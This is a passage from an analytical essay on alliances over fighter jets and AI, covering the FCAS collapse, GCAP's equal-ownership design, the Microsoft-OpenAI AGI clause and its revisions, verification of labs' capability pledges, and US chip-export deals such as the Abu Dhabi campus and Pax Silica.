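The governments made a last attempt at mediation in the spring. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *FCAS-Rüstungsprojekt von Deutschland und Frankreich offenbar gescheitert* names the mediators as Frank Haun, a former head of the German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, and Laurent Collet-Billon, who had long run France's arms procurement agency. By then the heads of the two companies had not spoken directly for months. On 18 April, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the mediation had failed and that the mediators would submit separate reports. The Straits Times' *Mediation fails in dispute over Franco-German fighter jet, Handelsblatt says* reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters the German mediator would call a joint fighter no longer feasible.

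Merz and Macron met at a summit in Montenegro in early June and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. German officials made the decision public on 8 June. Rinke's sources expected the rest of the project, including the combat cloud, to keep the name FCAS, partly so that Macron would not have to declare the end of the whole project. In July, Macron confirmed that work on the joint aircraft and its engine would stop but work on the cloud and other elements would continue.

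With the joint programme over, France is developing its own fighter. *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (Singsit, 2026) reported that Airbus, seven other German companies and a group of Spanish ones formed an alliance to pursue a new jet within days of the announcement. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, wants a decision by the end of March 2027 on whether Germany will join GCAP or back a separate project led by Airbus, according to *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (AviationPros, 2026).

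### Learning races

A theory of business alliances could explain why partners with so much to gain together would split up. In *The dynamics of learning alliances*, Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) studied companies that join forces to learn from one another. They argued that companies in an alliance compete most when a partner's private benefits are large compared with its common benefits. A partner that can use what it learns outside the alliance has reason to learn fast and then leave, before the slower partner has finished learning.

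The size of a company's private benefits depends partly on what Khanna and colleagues call relative scope, which is roughly how much of the company's business the alliance covers. A company that makes drones, helicopters and satellites as well as fighters has many more uses outside the alliance for what it learns than one whose only product is the alliance's fighter. Khanna (1998) argues in a companion article that the choice of what an alliance covers affects how it develops and ends.

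Learning would lead a partner to leave a joint programme if it made building alone worth more than staying. Suppose a joint aircraft takes four years, costs each of two partners 10 a year and is worth 50 to each when finished. At the start neither can build one alone, so each has an outside option of 0. Joining is worth 50 − 40 = 10, and both join. After two years each has 20 left to pay, so staying is now worth 50 − 20 = 30. A partner that has learned little still has no better option and stays. But if one partner has learned enough to build its own aircraft for a net gain of 35, it leaves, and the other has spent 20 on an aircraft it cannot finish.

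In this example, leaving gets harder to justify over time. At the start, a partner would decline to join if it had an alternative worth more than 10. After two years, it would leave only for one worth more than 30, because the money it has already spent no longer counts. A learning race breaks up a programme only if what a partner learns raises the value of its alternative faster than its remaining costs fall. Private benefits in unrelated products don't directly affect the decision to leave, since a partner that has already learned the skill keeps those benefits either way. But they give a partner a reason to learn the skill early and to assign its best people to learning instead of to the joint product.

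Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, objected that the framework's simple economic models leave it somewhat disconnected from how people manage alliances. The objection also applies to the example above. Partners rarely know when they have finished learning, and a manager who likes the other side's engineers may share more than the contract requires.

FCAS fits the theory only in part. If Dassault feared that Airbus would learn to design a whole fighter at Dassault's expense, one would expect disputes over intellectual property and control. Julien argues that Berlin and Airbus had a replacement ready while publicly blaming the French. Airbus announced its new alliance quickly, which is consistent with that claim but also with ordinary prudence. Faury had said in February that Airbus would back two jets, and a company facing months of deadlock would be foolish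 not to look for other partners.

The rest of the evidence suggests that no partner won a race. The partners had committed only a few per cent of the planned cost and had built no test aircraft, so the programme had produced relatively little foreground knowledge for any of them to take away. Germany also emerged unable to build a fighter alone. In Presse Augsburg's *Pistorius will Kampfjet-Entscheidung bis Ende März 2027*, Pistorius says that German industry cannot manage such a project by itself and that the companies say so too.

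France went its own way, but it had a good outside option from the start because Dassault already made the Rafale. Alongside *FCAS future fighter jet collapse*, Shephard Media reports potentially huge Rafale orders in Asia and an upgrade meant to keep the jet relevant until the 2040s. Lieshout's point about outside options explains France's choice better than a learning race does, because Dassault could hold out for control with the Rafale to fall back on. Fear of a learning race may still have made Dassault less willing to compromise, even if nobody had yet learned enough to leave.

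Partners in an AI programme would have more reason for that fear. The know-how behind a fighter is partly held in factories, test ranges and the habits of large teams. But a useful AI training method may fit in a short document, and an engineer who understands it can apply it elsewhere within weeks. A partner's prospects outside the programme could therefore improve sharply early on, when most of the bill is still unpaid and leaving costs least.

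### GCAP's equal company and late money

GCAP's partners gave the design of their aircraft to a company they jointly own. Edgewing, formed in 2025, belongs to Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement, a Japanese company set up for the purpose. Each holds 33.3 per cent, according to TSN's *Британія, Італія та Японія створюють винищувач нового покоління*. Taylor (2026), in *Next-generation fighter design work funded under trinational program*, describes Edgewing as the prime contractor and the aircraft's design authority, the body responsible for the whole design. One group of companies from all three countries works on the sensors and communications, and another works on the engine.

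The governments also have a joint body, the GCAP Agency, which manages the programme for all three and signs the contracts with Edgewing. The leading roles are spread among the countries. The agency's chief executive, Masami Oka, signed for the three nations, while Edgewing has its headquarters in Britain and an Italian chief executive. In FCAS, two rival companies each led part of the system and argued over the limits of their authority. GCAP's companies can still argue, but they have a shared board where they can do so, and no single national company is in charge of the aircraft.

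Funding the work has been harder than dividing it. In April 2026 the agency gave Edgewing a contract worth £686 million. A second contract, worth £4.6 billion over 18 months, followed on 3 July (Airforce Technology, *Edgewing secures £4.6bn deal for next stage of GCAP fighter project*, 2026). Budget constraints delayed that contract by nine months, according to Indian Defense News' *UK, Italy And Japan Seal £4.6 Billion Contract With Edgewing* (2026). Kington's *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (2026) reported that Britain found the money on the day the jet's funding was due to run out.

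Japan, which is anxious to have the aircraft by 2035, had voiced frustration at Britain's late payment. But Japanese officials could see that the money was late because Britain was struggling with its budget, and they could see when Britain committed £8.6 billion to GCAP over four years. It was harder for them to check whether BAE's engineers were sharing everything they knew.

Germany's interest in joining has tested the arrangement of equal shares. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered Merz a part in GCAP in October. In November the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, had firmly opposed an equal role for Germany and suggested that it become an observer, as Canada already is, with no part in the design. Italian and Japanese officials worried about delay and losing contracts to German companies, and a German official called the proposal unacceptable,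 according to Mediafax.

Italy's defence ministry denied that it was trying to keep Germany out. It said that observer status would give Germany information immediately and lead to full membership later, according to UA.News' *Italy offers Germany observer status in GCAP*. On the public record, both versions could be true, since Italy may welcome Germany in principle and still prefer that it join after the founders have allocated the most instructive work.

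The founders' reluctance makes sense under fair return. If Germany joined as an equal fourth member, each founder's share of both the cost and the work would fall from a third to a quarter. Each founder's finance ministry would save money, but its industry would lose contracts. For each founder's companies to keep as much work as before, the total would have to grow by a third, through German orders or exports. Britain has had the most trouble funding its share, which may be one reason it is keener on a fourth member than Italy or Japan are.

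Portal Obronny's *Polska puka do drzwi GCAP. Warszawa zainteresowana udziałem w charakterze obserwatora* reports that Japanese officials also worry any new partner would force the founders to renegotiate a division of work they have already settled. Snidal argues that adding members eases concern over relative gains, but this assumes that new members can join without reopening the bargain. Poland has also asked about becoming an observer. In late November 2026, Germany was still exploring whether to join, according to Shephard Media's *November crewed air roundup*.

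### Why Italy's complaint did not end GCAP

Italy has also complained publicly that Britain was withholding technology from its partners, even though the two countries own equal shares of the design company. The same kind of suspicion damaged FCAS, but Italy stayed in its programme and kept paying.

Equal ownership probably helped, perhaps because it lets Italy keep its say over the aircraft even when it loses an argument over one technology. It did not make British engineers more open. Leonardo's one-third stake in Edgewing gives it a claim on what the company designs and a place to press for more. The stake does not force BAE to hand over background knowledge, and Italy's complaint suggests that equal ownership alone did not satisfy it.

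Italy also has few good alternatives. GCAP's three members need to replace ageing jets and want to depend less on American aircraft. Leaving would mean starting again, joining another project late or buying from someone else. The end of FCAS's joint fighter removed one project Italy might have joined. Italy may believe Britain is keeping a large private benefit and still find staying worth more than its outside option.

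Italy's behaviour over German membership supports the view that it intends to stay in GCAP. A government about to leave would have little reason to care whether a fourth member took contracts from its companies. Italian officials apparently do care, which suggests that they expect GCAP to bring their industry gains worth protecting. Their public complaints may even be a sign of commitment, since a partner that intends to stay has more to gain from changing how the programme works.

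GCAP's survival so far does not prove that equal shares work, because the programme may not have had time to fail. It signed its £4.6 billion contract about three and a half years after its launch. FCAS was still going at that age, and signed its own largest contract when it was nearly two years older. France and Germany gave up on FCAS almost nine years after its launch, a point that GCAP will not reach until late 2031.

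### Different aircraft or a quarrel over control

Distrust may have had little to do with the end of FCAS. France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany did not. A carrier jet needs a stronger undercarriage and structure than one that only uses runways. States that need different aircraft have good reason to end a joint programme even if they trust each other completely.

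The difference in requirements cannot by itself explain the collapse in 2026, because it already existed in 2017. Macron's office said that France's needs had been part of the plan from the outset, so Germany had known about them for years. The difference might matter more as the project moves from studies to a final design, when the partners can no longer put off the choice. What Germany wanted may also have changed, since Merz had questioned whether his air force would need a new piloted fighter.

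The politicians' explanations are weak evidence, because each suited the person who gave it. Merz cited different needs, which gave Germany a reason to leave without having to win an argument with Dassault. Macron's office wanted the programme to continue and described the trouble as industrial. Pistorius told French and German members of parliament on 9 November that the companies had failed to agree and that governments were not to blame. But he implicitly criticised governments when he conceded that the founders had spent too much effort on the "ideological superstructure" and too little on organisation and contracts.

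The subject of the companies' dispute is more informative. A disagreement over who picks the suppliers or owns a patent could arise even if the same aircraft suited both countries perfectly, so one customer's need to land on a ship does not explain it. Merz made his remarks in February 2026, when the partnership was already in serious trouble after about a year of deadlock over control.

The survival of the combat cloud fits both explanations. France and Germany both need their aircraft to exchange data, so partners who split over requirements would keep the network. Dassault also had less reason to fight over the network, because others were leading it. If the companies now quarrel over who controls the cloud's software, that could separate the two explanations, because different needs for the aircraft can't be the reason.

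GCAP's members stayed together despite a complaint about withheld technology, and they apparently had no disagreement over requirements as deep as the one between France and Germany. This suggests that distrust over know-how is not enough to end a programme when the partners want the same product. But the founders' worries about losing contracts to Germany show that workshare can divide states even when none of them wants a nuclear-capable or carrier-capable jet.

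The two explanations also reinforce each other. Suppose that in the earlier example one partner values the finished aircraft at 35 instead of 50, because part of its money buys features it will never use. After two years, staying is worth 15 to it instead of 30, so it would leave for a much weaker alternative. It also has less reason to accept the other side's leadership to reach agreement. Most plausibly, the fight over control stopped work on FCAS, and Germany's limited need for this particular jet made its government unwilling to do what was needed to restart it.

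Partners in an AI programme may find different requirements easier to handle, because they can train one general model together and then each adapt a copy to their own purposes. An aircraft designer has to decide at the start whether the plane must operate from a carrier. Adapting the model would not settle a dispute over who directs the training run, or some other differences, such as one partner wanting to publish the weights and another wanting to keep them secret.

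The mediators' two reports would be the best evidence on the main obstacle to FCAS. If Haun and Collet-Billon found a design that both air forces could accept but no agreement on who should lead it, the main obstacle was control. If they settled the leadership but still had no common design, it was conflicting requirements. Germany's talks with GCAP could provide another test. If Germany is satisfied with the jet but refuses to join because its companies would get too little of the work, requirements will look like the smaller part of the problem.

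## Microsoft, OpenAI and the question of who declares a capability reached

Partners in AI may not agree on what they have built. France and Germany, which could not agree on who should design their fighter, would still have agreed on whether it could fly. For almost seven years, part of what Microsoft received from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outdoes people at most kinds of work. Neither company had a test that could prove whether it had.

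The Microsoft and OpenAI case is the best documented of its kind, because the companies published many of their terms and a lawsuit later exposed some internal papers. Both companies are American, and a court can enforce their contracts. The case is therefore evidence of how firms, rather than states, handle a capability they cannot prove.

### What each company put in

OpenAI (2019) announced in July that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider, renting it compute through Azure. Microsoft (2019) described the aim as a platform on which OpenAI would create new AI technologies. OpenAI needed a lot of money for compute but did not want to raise it by building a product, because that would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them.

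Microsoft also gave up compute that its own researchers wanted. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained this in May 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. According to GeekWire, Nadella said Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". He had written in an April 2022 email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computer's software, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM.

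In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting that a total investment of $13 billion would return $92 billion, about seven times as much. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

### A clause that one side controlled

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit board controlled the company in which Microsoft invested. In 2023 VentureBeat, citing OpenAI's website, reported that the board's six members would determine when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft had accepted its request to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

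By then OpenAI had published two descriptions of AGI. Its charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its 2019 announcement describes a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A model could come close to the 2019 description without meeting the charter's if it knew more law, medicine and mathematics than anyone alive but could not do a week of office work unsupervised.

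OpenAI's staff trained and tested the models, so they had the best evidence of what the models could do. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI, because it could then keep technology and revenue that it otherwise had to share. Microsoft stood to lose its share of both, so it had reason to deny that any system was AGI, however capable. Each company would have had grounds to doubt the other's opinion, even if both were honest.

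Suppose OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and owes Microsoft 20 per cent of it for four more years. A declaration that ended these payments would save OpenAI $40 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. If OpenAI alone decides, it gains from a false declaration whenever the lawsuits and lost goodwill cost it less than $40 billion. Even if Microsoft thinks there is only a one in ten chance of a false declaration, it expects to lose $4 billion and has a reason to look for other suppliers.

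The board faced some restraints. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, told VentureBeat that OpenAI was trying to keep a majority of directors who held no equity in the company. Such directors would not have profited personally from a declaration. Siegler, a technology commentator, wrote that the board had to consult Microsoft, but still called the arrangement a huge conflict of interest. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to letting the board decide, but warned that Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict directly with the nonprofit's.

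Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration, according to Fortune (2025), and the clause was seen as possible leverage for OpenAI in negotiations. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* dates the clause's exposure to a document leak in July 2025, although OpenAI had stated the principle publicly by 2023. OpenAI never used the clause to end its payments, which were still running when the companies rewrote their terms in 2026. The Decoder noted that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, which makes it seem less likely that he was preparing to declare it. The clause could still have affected negotiations without being used.

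### Profit as a substitute for intelligence

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. According to the report, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, relaying the same report, describes the profit test as an addition to the older comparison with human work. The companies had not disclosed the agreement.

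Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argued that the test favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI had never made a profit and so the partnership would last more or less forever. It assumed that the test required $100 billion in annual profits, but the wording Willison quotes refers to total profits. Even that total was far off, since OpenAI did not expect its first profitable year until 2029.

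The wording weakens the test because it requires only that OpenAI have systems *able* to generate $100 billion in profits, not that it actually earn them. OpenAI might try to show this ability with a forecast, which Microsoft could dispute just as it could dispute a claim about intelligence.

The $100 billion figure may still have reassured Microsoft as an investor. If it was the most that early investors could receive, the clause would take effect only when OpenAI could pay them that full amount. Smith's projected $92 billion would be most of that sum, if both figures count the same profits. The $100 billion figure would be less reassuring to Microsoft as a seller of software built on OpenAI's models, because it would need a new supplier however well the investment had done.

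### The expert panel of October 2025

By early 2025 the partnership also had an end date. Microsoft (2025) announced in January that, through 2030, it would keep its access to OpenAI's technology, the two companies would keep sharing revenue with each other, and OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models) would remain exclusive to Azure. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal.

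A larger revision followed in October, after almost a year of difficult negotiations. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would keep the right to declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies also reduced the effect of a declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails.

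Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, was less secure because it would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Model weights and architecture did not count as research, so Microsoft would keep its rights to them. This division fits Khanna and colleagues' theory of learning races, since the methods would help Microsoft build the next model without OpenAI.

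OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would face compute limits well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the restructured company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

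Nobody outside the companies could tell how the panel would decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had named neither its members nor its criteria, and that Altman and Nadella had no shared definition of AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also found it unclear which definition the panel would use. Independent experts can correct for a conflict of interest, but they still need a definition of AGI to apply.

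Even a flawed panel would have helped. If it confirmed one false declaration in ten, a false declaration in the example above would be worth $4 billion to OpenAI on average instead of $40 billion. But the panel might also reject a true declaration, and OpenAI would then keep paying for a right that should have ended.

### What changed in 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI, the process for verifying it, the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive licence were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The companies described their partnership as "grounded in mutual trust".

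Two months later they changed most of those terms. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Azure would remain OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products would normally appear there first. Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

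| Term | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, with or without AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or until 2030 if that is sooner | Not in the announcement |
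| Compute limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI technology to build AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not in the announcement |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect, and he is right about the payments and the main licence. But OpenAI and Microsoft published the same terms, which don't mention research methods. Unless the full contract also changed the term covering those methods, Microsoft could still lose access to them before 2030 if the panel verified a declaration of AGI.

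GeekWire, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion, and AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives the rate as 20 per cent of revenue. On those figures, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion of sales. Further growth then benefits Microsoft only through its shares in OpenAI and its cloud business. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* says neither company has confirmed the rate. It also reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI between July and September 2026, nearly 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. The split between revenue share and payments for Azure is not public.

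Both companies now have better alternatives to the partnership. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reported in June that Microsoft was building its own frontier models. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*, OpenAI buys compute elsewhere but still depends on Microsoft enough to list a change in the partnership, or its end, as a business risk. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure. Better alternatives make it easier to leave, as Lieshout's argument implies, but the two companies have loosened the partnership and kept it going.

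### What each remedy leaves open to manipulation

Microsoft and OpenAI tried four ways of dealing with a capability that neither could prove had been reached. The table lists what each company could manipulate under each of them. There is no public evidence of manipulation by either company.

| Remedy | What OpenAI could manipulate | What Microsoft could manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| A financial proxy | Its spending, the timing of its sales and its profit forecasts | The price of cloud services it sells to OpenAI |
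| A fixed date | When it finishes its best work | How much it learns before the date |
| An outside panel | When it declares AGI and what evidence it presents | Its objections to the panel's members, definition and evidence |
| No trigger | Which sales count towards the payments, and when it makes them | Little, apart from disputes over the accounts |

Auditors can check past profits more easily than intelligence, but profits are a poor guide to intelligence. A company can make $100 billion from a popular product that is far from AGI, or build an extraordinarily capable system and lose money for years, especially if it spends everything on the next one.

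A fixed end date for Microsoft's rights leaves the least to argue about, because both sides can tell when it has passed. But nobody knows what OpenAI will have built by then. Microsoft will have rights to AGI for several years if OpenAI reaches it in 2028, but may have none if OpenAI reaches it in 2033. As the date approaches, OpenAI also has more reason to delay its best work until afterwards.

Of the four approaches, only a panel examines the capability directly, and to do so it needs a definition and honest evidence. The October 2025 panel could verify a declaration only after OpenAI had made one. OpenAI would usually want to declare early, but the compute limits on Microsoft gave OpenAI one reason to wait, because they applied only until AGI was declared.

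Removing the trigger did the most for trust between the partners, because a declaration by one of them was no longer worth $40 billion. But the clause was also meant to keep AGI out of commercial hands. The October 2025 agreement had already partly removed this protection by extending Microsoft's rights to systems built after AGI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and held 26 per cent of it at the restructuring. The Foundation can therefore still direct what OpenAI does with such a system, but Microsoft has a licence to it through 2032. The people for whom OpenAI had reserved AGI took no part in the negotiations.

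For partners who cannot define the capability they are worried about, fixed dates for the most valuable rights look like the best of these choices. They can leave a panel to decide smaller matters, where a wrong decision would do either side less harm.

### Rival laboratories that promise restraint

Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI could gain by overstating what a model could do. Rival laboratories face a similar problem when they promise each other to stop at some dangerous capability, except that their incentive is to understate what their models can do.

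It is harder to detect when a developer understates what its model can do than when it overstates it. If a developer claims that its model can do a certain job, an examiner can ask the model to do it. Success shows that the model can do the job, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the examiner may have prompted it badly or the developer may have trained it to fail. An examiner therefore needs more access to check a developer's promise to limit a model's capabilities than to check a claim that the model has reached one.

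In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the exercise as an example of cross-red-teaming, in which laboratories probe each other's systems for dangerous behaviour. Felstead argues that such tests can reveal problems a developer has missed in its own work. But the two companies tested models they had already released, so neither learned what the other was still developing. By Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, the exchange was also weak evidence of good intentions, because a laboratory with something to hide could have taken part at little risk.

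Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory, could see more. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. The value of these pledges depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see. With access only to finished models, they could do little more than OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. To find out whether a laboratory had understated a capability, they would probably need access to unreleased models, training records and internal test results, and the freedom to publish their findings without the laboratory's permission.

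Laboratories must also consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead identifies four possible concerns under American law: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging competitively sensitive information. The risk depends on what the laboratories agree to do. Exchanging safety tests need not affect prices or output, though engineers could accidentally reveal commercial secrets. An agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold is a much more obvious problem, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

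Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may deter laboratories from cooperating, even if their fear of breaking the law is unfounded. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors could benefit consumers. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to say what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Felstead proposes new guidance and legislation, including safe harbours that would protect specified kinds of cooperation from legal action.

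An intermediary can reduce the need for rivals to exchange secrets. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit through which they have voluntarily agreed to share information. Felstead notes that very few details of the agreement are public. He sees a role for the forum but expects direct agreements between laboratories to allow deeper cooperation and binding commitments.

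Embedded evaluators could also protect commercial secrets, by telling the public that a model is dangerous without telling rivals how its developer built it. Each laboratory can admit them on its own, without an agreement that limits competition. But if the evaluators found a reason for all the laboratories to slow down together, the companies would again need either the kind of agreement that antitrust law makes risky or a government willing to order the slowdown.

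## American-led arrangements in which partners depend on access

Microsoft could have gone to court if OpenAI had cut off its access to the models in breach of their contract. A foreign government that relies on American AI has much less protection, because the United States can change its export rules without other countries' consent. Many governments accept that risk and offer money, building sites, electricity, minerals or a large market in the hope of getting American chips and models they could not make themselves.

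These arrangements involve less joint development than the fighter programmes did. The partners help build data centres and supply chains, but American companies train the models and the US government can decide who outside the United States uses them. Partners therefore worry less about how design work is divided than about whether the access they are paying for will last five years, while American officials worry about where the technology will end up.

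### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 Donald Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati technology company G42 would build it, and American companies would run data centres there. The first large project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Its builders planned to open the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the campus's full capacity, in 2026.

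The White House said that the UAE had promised in return to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Two months earlier, the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE also contributes to the supply of minerals. A columnist in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan wrote in November 2026 that the Abu Dhabi holding company ADQ had provided $600 million of the first $1.8 billion pledged to a critical-minerals consortium that includes an American government finance agency.

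The campus needs advanced Nvidia chips, and the US Commerce Department must license their export. American officials feared that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. G42 had worked with Chinese suppliers, and promised to remove their equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. As part of the 2025 deal, the UAE also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion.

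The licences came slowly, with Bloomberg reporting the first approvals under the deal in October 2025, five months after the announcement. They covered chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, and officials had linked them to progress on Emirati investment. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. A year later, the Al Bayan columnist described the campus as still under development.

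Linking licences to investment lets each side risk a little at a time, an approach that fits Kydd's theory of costly signals. But the two sides face different risks, because the UAE cannot take back a finished data centre or an investment in Texas, while the United States can always refuse the next licence. Chips already in Abu Dhabi are harder to withdraw, though they lose value as newer ones appear. The UAE has some protection in Falcon, a family of open models developed in Abu Dhabi, which it could keep using if American companies withdrew theirs. However, Falcon trails the best American models, so relying on it would make poor use of a very expensive 5-gigawatt campus.

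### How a partner can be held up

Economists use the term "hold-up" for the danger that one side will make an investment that is worth much less without the other side's cooperation, and the other side will then demand better terms. The investor often gives in, because by then refusing would leave it worse off.

Suppose a campus costs 60 to build. It is worth 100 with American chips and models and 25 without them, because its owner could then run only older systems. The United States at first asks for investment or policy concessions worth 15 in return for access. Once the campus is finished, the United States raises its demand to 50.

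| What the partner does | Value of the campus | Cost of building | Price of access | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds, and the original terms hold | 100 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Builds, then pays the higher price | 100 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Builds, then refuses the higher price | 25 | 60 | 0 | −35 |

The partner pays, because −10 is better than −35, but it would have done better never to build. It can foresee this. If *q* is its estimate of the chance that the price will rise to 50, the expected value of building is 25 − 35*q*, so it builds only if *q* is below about 0.71. As with the hidden split in the earlier example, an honest government can lose the deal if its partner doubts it enough.

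After construction, the United States could demand up to 75, the difference between the campus's value with American technology and without it. A partner can reduce that figure by building in stages. After spending 30 on the first half of the campus, it would have at most 37.5 to lose, and it could leave the second half unbuilt if the terms changed.

A second supplier helps even if the partner never uses it. If another country's technology would make the finished campus worth 60 instead of 25, the United States could demand at most 40, and the partner would break even in the worst case.

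### What Pax Silica's members have promised

Pax Silica is the State Department's attempt to organise AI supply chains with many partners at once. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom as signing alongside the United States that day. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* adds the Netherlands and the UAE, but the Al Bayan columnist describes the UAE as joining later.

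Pax Silica's members want to depend less on China. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by the columnist, China refined 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and made 94 per cent of sintered permanent magnets, which go into products from electric cars to weapons. When India joined in February 2026, Helberg said the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). The State Department had always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), though some observers took it for a semiconductor club whose members could enforce chokepoints on everyone else.

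Membership grew quickly. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine new parties joined at a summit on 25 June 2026, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten new countries that week. Nearly three dozen countries also signed a declaration committing them to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Light rules make it easier for American companies to sell AI in those countries, so governments that signed contributed market access even if they paid nothing.

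The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, described protecting both as a shared endeavour, and resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on subjects including AI adoption, supply chains and security. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full declaration with the State Department's note.

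None of this obliges a member to supply a set amount of anything, or entitles it to a chip or a model. The signatories set no deadlines, penalties or procedure for settling disputes. They recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in the preamble, and did not specify who should give whom access to what. They also did not agree on a name for the subject. The text refers throughout to "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

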